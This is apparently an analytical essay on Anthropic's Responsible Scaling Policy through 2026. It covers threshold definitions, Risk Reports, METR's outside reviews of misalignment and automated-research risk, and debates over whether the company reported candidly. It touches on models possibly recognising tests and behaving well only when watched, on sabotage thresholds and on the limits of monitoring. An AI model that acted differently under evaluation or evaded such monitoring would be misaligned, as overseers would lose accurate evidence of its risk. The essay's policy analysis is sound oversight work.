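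Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was harder to rule out. The main evidence in the Risk Report was as follows:

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems | Solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 |
| First set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Second set of AI research tasks | 0.613, above the rule-out line of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it met the threshold |
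| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

Once a model scores above the rule-out line, Anthropic can't use that test to argue that the model is unable to replace a researcher, though the score doesn't show that it is able to. This made the staff survey very important. Anthropic asked staff whether, with better supporting software, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said that it could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

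In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but thought the process looked flimsy. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that only 11 of the 16 survey respondents had initially given a strong signal, and worried about groupthink and social pressure. The Risk Report gives only the final count. METR later reviewed that part of the report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

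The survey respondents knew the job and had used the model, and they described specific weaknesses. But they worked for the company that would have to deal with the consequences of a positive finding. Anthropic made their verdict matter less by agreeing to write the sabotage report whatever they said. As with the ASL-3 activation, it accepted a requirement it could meet and left open whether the model had crossed the threshold.

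Anthropic could not do the same at CBRN-4, where the requirements were much heavier, and the evidence was also becoming less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on the creative biology questions, up from 0.45 for Claude Opus 4. It exceeded the lower cut-off on all six computational biology tasks and the upper cut-off on three, a clear improvement over Claude Opus 4.

Other results suggested that the model was below the threshold. In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and 1.8 would have been enough for Anthropic to rule out the threshold. Specialists who questioned the model found it useful for speed and breadth but not consistently capable of original ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and the risk was low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It acknowledged that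 it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, published a long personal explanation on the day version 3.0 took effect. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and started pushing for the change a month later.

The old policy was generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers once a model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging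 to Anthropic, and he thought the public would gain little from it.

He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

This is the most direct evidence that the incentive critics described existed inside the company. It concerns how staff judged results, and Karnofsky did not say anyone had skipped tests or run them badly. His assurance that the judgements were reasonable deserves less weight than his admission of pressure, since he had a stake in both the policy and the company. The admission was also partly in his interest, because it supports the case for the change he was defending.

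Karnofsky concluded that a commitment is more useful when it is ambitious but achievable. The goal of resisting jailbreaks had been both, so people across the company organised themselves around it. The ASL-4 goals, he thought, were so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He also worried that people who find a rule unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

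He rejected a promise to pause alone for a related reason. Anthropic would probably lose the ability to show that a model was safe long before it could convince others that the model was dangerous. He expected that if it paused in between, it would look alarmist while its rivals gained investors and recruits. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he did not think anyone could reliably specify them in advance.

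### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The automated research threshold, roughly the old AI R&D-5, covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 as a separate threshold and added one for sabotage.

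| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
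| Opportunities for serious sabotage by AI | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models' own goals |

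For AI models that could help create new weapons or automate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, but it no longer promises to reach that level unilaterally.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It had also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Moving the strict requirements into a list of recommendations is more open, but has a similar practical effect on Anthropic's own obligations.

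The company added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, such as outperforming the hundreds of outside researchers in its reward programme at finding jailbreaks. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promised to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal just because it could not meet it.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. In the report, Anthropic must state whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust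 must also approve the report.

An appendix still contains some promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead in building a model that reaches the automated research threshold and cannot yet make a strong safety argument. It will also do so if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker. Anthropic judges whether either situation applies, and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

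### How binding was the old promise?

The earlier policy had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the clause's wording over time. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

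The commitment to pause was therefore always conditional, and after October 2024 the condition was much easier to meet. But the clause was in a footnote, while Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund blame the company for failing to correct the impression that this commitment was binding. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, and said he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had foreseen how hard it would be to revise.

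Anthropic changed the policy before the situation it feared arose. It wrote in version 3.0 that no responsible developer had yet had to pause while less careful ones pressed ahead, but that this was likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky preferred to revise the policy early because he thought invoking the clause at the last moment would teach other companies to drop commitments that became inconvenient.

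### Does removing the penalty make a company more honest?

Karnofsky argued that staff would find it easier to write honest Risk Reports if an unwelcome conclusion did not automatically stop the company's work. This follows from the incentive argument, since in the numerical example a company that loses no money when a test shows danger has no financial reason to prefer the quick test.

But the safeguards were the reason for testing. Under the old show-danger rule, the chance of a dangerous model without safeguards was 3% with the thorough test and 21% with the quick one. If a positive result has no consequences, that chance rises to 30%, however well the company tests.

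The new approach therefore depends on what people do with a published finding. Suppose the company now runs the thorough test, which finds a dangerous model in 27% of all cases, and a published finding leads to safeguards with probability p. The chance of an unprotected dangerous model is then 30% − 27% × p. This is lower than the 21% under the old rule with a quick test only if p is more than one third. If the company would have tested thoroughly under the old rule, the new one can at best match it.

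Williams and Freund doubt that publishing reports will constrain Anthropic as much as its old promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas reporting an unacceptable risk but justifying deployment anyway would attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. Karnofsky thought that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews would still push staff to meet the goals, though he said it was an open question how strongly.

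Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards. This defence is reasonable if the old promise was worth little, but accepting it means accepting much of what critics had said since 2023 about voluntary commitments.

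The first Risk Report does not show whether honesty improved. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its models had reached the sabotage threshold and that its ASL-3 models might have reached the threshold for known weapons. But it believed that it already met the recommended standard in both cases, so it could make these admissions without having to do more. It placed all its models below the two thresholds with the most demanding recommendations.

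Anthropic could instead have kept the requirement and let outsiders judge the evidence. It wrote in version 3.0 that the best system would probably have third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Williams and Freund replied that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation. They also suggested promises it could keep on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. In the forum discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was sadder about what looked like an evasion of responsibility over regulation.

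Williams and Freund concluded that, for the time being, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model at the automated research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions. Declaring that a model has reached the threshold can therefore still bring unwelcome scrutiny, although a critical review would harm the company far less than a pause would.

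## March to December 2026: testing and outside review under the new policy

Karnofsky had argued that Anthropic's staff would write more honest reports once an unwelcome finding no longer stopped the company's work. Outsiders could first check his claim in the months after February 2026. By December, Anthropic had amended its policy four times, published a second Risk Report and declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, that declaration might have forced a long pause.

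### What Anthropic now has to do

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. It was still the latest version on November 6, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

In this version, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example by testing capabilities, and to share what it finds. The policy does not specify how often to test, or which tests and elicitation methods to use. An outsider would therefore have a much harder time proving a breach of this promise than proving a missed testing deadline under the 2023 policy.

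The firm deadlines now apply to publications. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

As in version 3.0, an outside review is automatic only if a Risk Report covers a model at the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information about the risk. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. In an automatic review, the reviewers receive the full report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust decide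 whether the public version omits too much. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object.

### Four amendments between April and July

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | New definition of the automated research threshold | Harder on one reading of the old text, easier in other ways |
| 3.2, April 29 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight, same thresholds |
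| 3.3, May 26 | New definition of the novel-weapons threshold | Harder on ability, easier on scale of harm |
| 3.4, July 8 | Second new definition of the automated research threshold | Harder |

Version 3.0 had set the automated research threshold at compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling the pace of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said in version 3.1 it meant the pace of progress.

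The two readings set very different thresholds. In Anthropic's example, a company normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Researchers' work is only one input to that gain, so Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up their work roughly four- to ninefold to double the overall pace, and perhaps tenfold to sustain the doubled pace. In the February survey, the median respondent thought that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, so on the productivity reading Anthropic would already have had some evidence that it had met its threshold.

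Other edits in version 3.1 made the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic's models could now also meet it by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic could count a doubling it expected as well as one it had observed, a change that became important in November. It also only had to find it "plausible" that automation was a substantial cause of the doubling.

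Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with an estimate of what it would have been without AI's help. In version 3.4, it added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Suppose that record was 10 points a year on some index of ability, progress without AI would by now have slowed to 5, and the actual pace is 12. Progress is then 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is enough under version 3.1, but only 1.2 times as fast as the record, which is not enough under version 3.4. Anthropic also changed the condition that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, which must now seem likely.

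Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which a constant or slowing pace would not show. This is reasonable, and a past record is easier to check than an estimate of what would have happened without AI, but the edit also made the threshold harder to reach.

The change to the novel-weapons threshold is more mixed. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new one requires only harm comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists and enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic also fixed the comparison at a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the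 spread of newer models can't make a dangerous model's contribution look smaller.

The new weapons threshold is probably harder to reach, because a model can give an expert team significant help long before it can replace a leading specialist. In February, Anthropic had concluded only "with substantial uncertainty" that its models had not reached the old threshold. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the new wording tracks the threat better, but not whether it makes the threshold harder or easier to reach. The next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the July edit to the research threshold took effect. Anthropic therefore changed both thresholds when it already had a good idea of where its models stood, though it announced both edits and none of this shows bad faith.

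### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four risk ratings worsened, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. A company that wanted only to look safe would have had good reason not to disclose that gap.

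Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Such tests can no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

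In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz liked that Anthropic discussed both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies' models already pose. But he complained that the company conceded versions of his objections several times without changing its conclusions.

In the misalignment section, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit any damage. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

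METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

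Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, if Anthropic did not adequately argue that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under the new policy, if the company argues poorly for a model's safety, it faces some embarrassment and perhaps more work on the next report. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide standard for misalignment, which calls for a "strong argument" that models will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. METR's verdict makes it doubtful that the August report met that standard.

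### Had Anthropic crossed the research threshold?

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's case on automated research in May. It objected that the February staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

From August to October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks investigating that possibility. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On November 5, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed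 about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

The estimate was uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, whereas Anthropic defines its threshold by AI's capabilities as a whole.

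On the same day, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in August.

The main problem was a difference between the public and private versions of the same report. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described research as faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"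 would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement that it was below the threshold matched its best guess, so it was not false, but it did not convey that the estimate was almost at the threshold. Anthropic gave the public this more favourable version even though reaching the threshold would not have required a pause. This is the best evidence that removing the penalty did not by itself make the reports candid.

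Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also noted that Anthropic had said a few days earlier in its S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, also published in November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but was uncertain. Then, in an amended S-1 on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

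### How both judgements can hold

Anthropic meets its threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress. For example, if it measured progress at 1.9 times the old pace with its current model but expected 2.3 times with the next one, it would meet the threshold because of what it expected. The system card and the S-1 are therefore compatible if the system card addressed only what Claude Mythos 5.2 could do.

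This explanation also makes the August report look worse, because the word "expect" had been in the policy since April. If Anthropic's central estimate in August was just below two and the pace was increasing, it is hard to see why the company did not already expect a doubling. It may have thought that the trend would level off, or that other conditions in the definition were not met.

The November determination required Anthropic to carry out the security research, logging and externally reviewed reporting it had planned for this threshold since version 3.0, and to test its models systematically for misalignment. Anthropic did not have to stop, because the policy still requires a delay only in the two situations set out in version 3.0, both of which depend on Anthropic's competitors.

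The wording leaves some doubt about when a review is required. The review is automatic when a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold". If the company met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it could argue that no current model crosses it, although the Trust could still request a review. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets this rule.

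### A second counterexample?

The determination is a second possible counterexample to the worry about incentives, after the ASL-3 activation. Anthropic announced an unwelcome conclusion about one of its most serious thresholds, under the harder definition it had adopted in July, and without clear proof from its current models. Karnofsky had expected a similar declaration under the pre-2026 policy to be extremely damaging to the company. The announcement gives some support to his prediction that Anthropic would find such admissions easier to make once they did it less harm.

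But this also follows from the incentive argument. By April, Anthropic had already launched the security research projects planned for this threshold, and METR was already reviewing its reports. Declaring that it had met the threshold added little to its burden, just as activating ASL-3 had added little once the classifiers were ready. The case shows that Anthropic will admit to crossing a threshold when doing so adds little burden, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the same finding meant stopping for a year.

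Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid in its S-1 that does not apply to a Risk Report, because a company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out important facts. Some investors may have welcomed evidence that Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR had just published an assessment that would have made a denial hard to defend. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR investigate, but the episode is better evidence that outside scrutiny is useful than that Anthropic would have been as candid without it.

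### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms are better than the ones METR had for the misalignment review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions.

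The new access affects the three pressure points to different degrees. It should help with weak testing, because evaluators who can see how staff tested a model can tell whether the staff stopped early or left out a basic elicitation technique. In the 11-week investigation, METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it depended partly on data the company supplied. Even with better access, METR can only report that a test was too quick and can't require another one.

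Access helps most when results are hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump followed by ordinary progress. METR could see a sustained acceleration because it also had results from unreleased models. Only someone with the private Risk Report could have noticed how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

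Redactions limit this benefit. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. This is a real risk, since the threshold exists because rapid progress is dangerous. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing, but other researchers could not check its reasoning. Brinsa complained that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the investigation to happen, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full report.

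METR's access is least useful for stopping Anthropic from changing a threshold, because Anthropic's board still approves changes to the policy. METR's staff can point out that a new definition is conveniently timed, but they cannot vote on it. Bank examiners have more power because they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct.

### Amodei's defence and the training delay

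In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly answered criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied on this point that the changes were necessary for flexibility.

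Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He listed decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, including its support for California's AI safety law and its strict safeguards against biological misuse. He thought these outweighed the items on Calvin's list, though he conceded that some of those were mistakes.

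Anthropic does need flexibility. It had trouble defining its research threshold even when it had the models to study, and a rule fixed in 2023 would have suited them badly. Amodei's list is also evidence that the company will sometimes make expensive choices about legislation and safeguards for the sake of safety. But a company that does so can still interpret its own test results too favourably, and flexible rules make that harder for outsiders to detect.

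In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and the policy's conditions for a mandatory delay did not require it. A company can therefore act cautiously even when its policy doesn't require it to, but it can also decide for itself when to resume.
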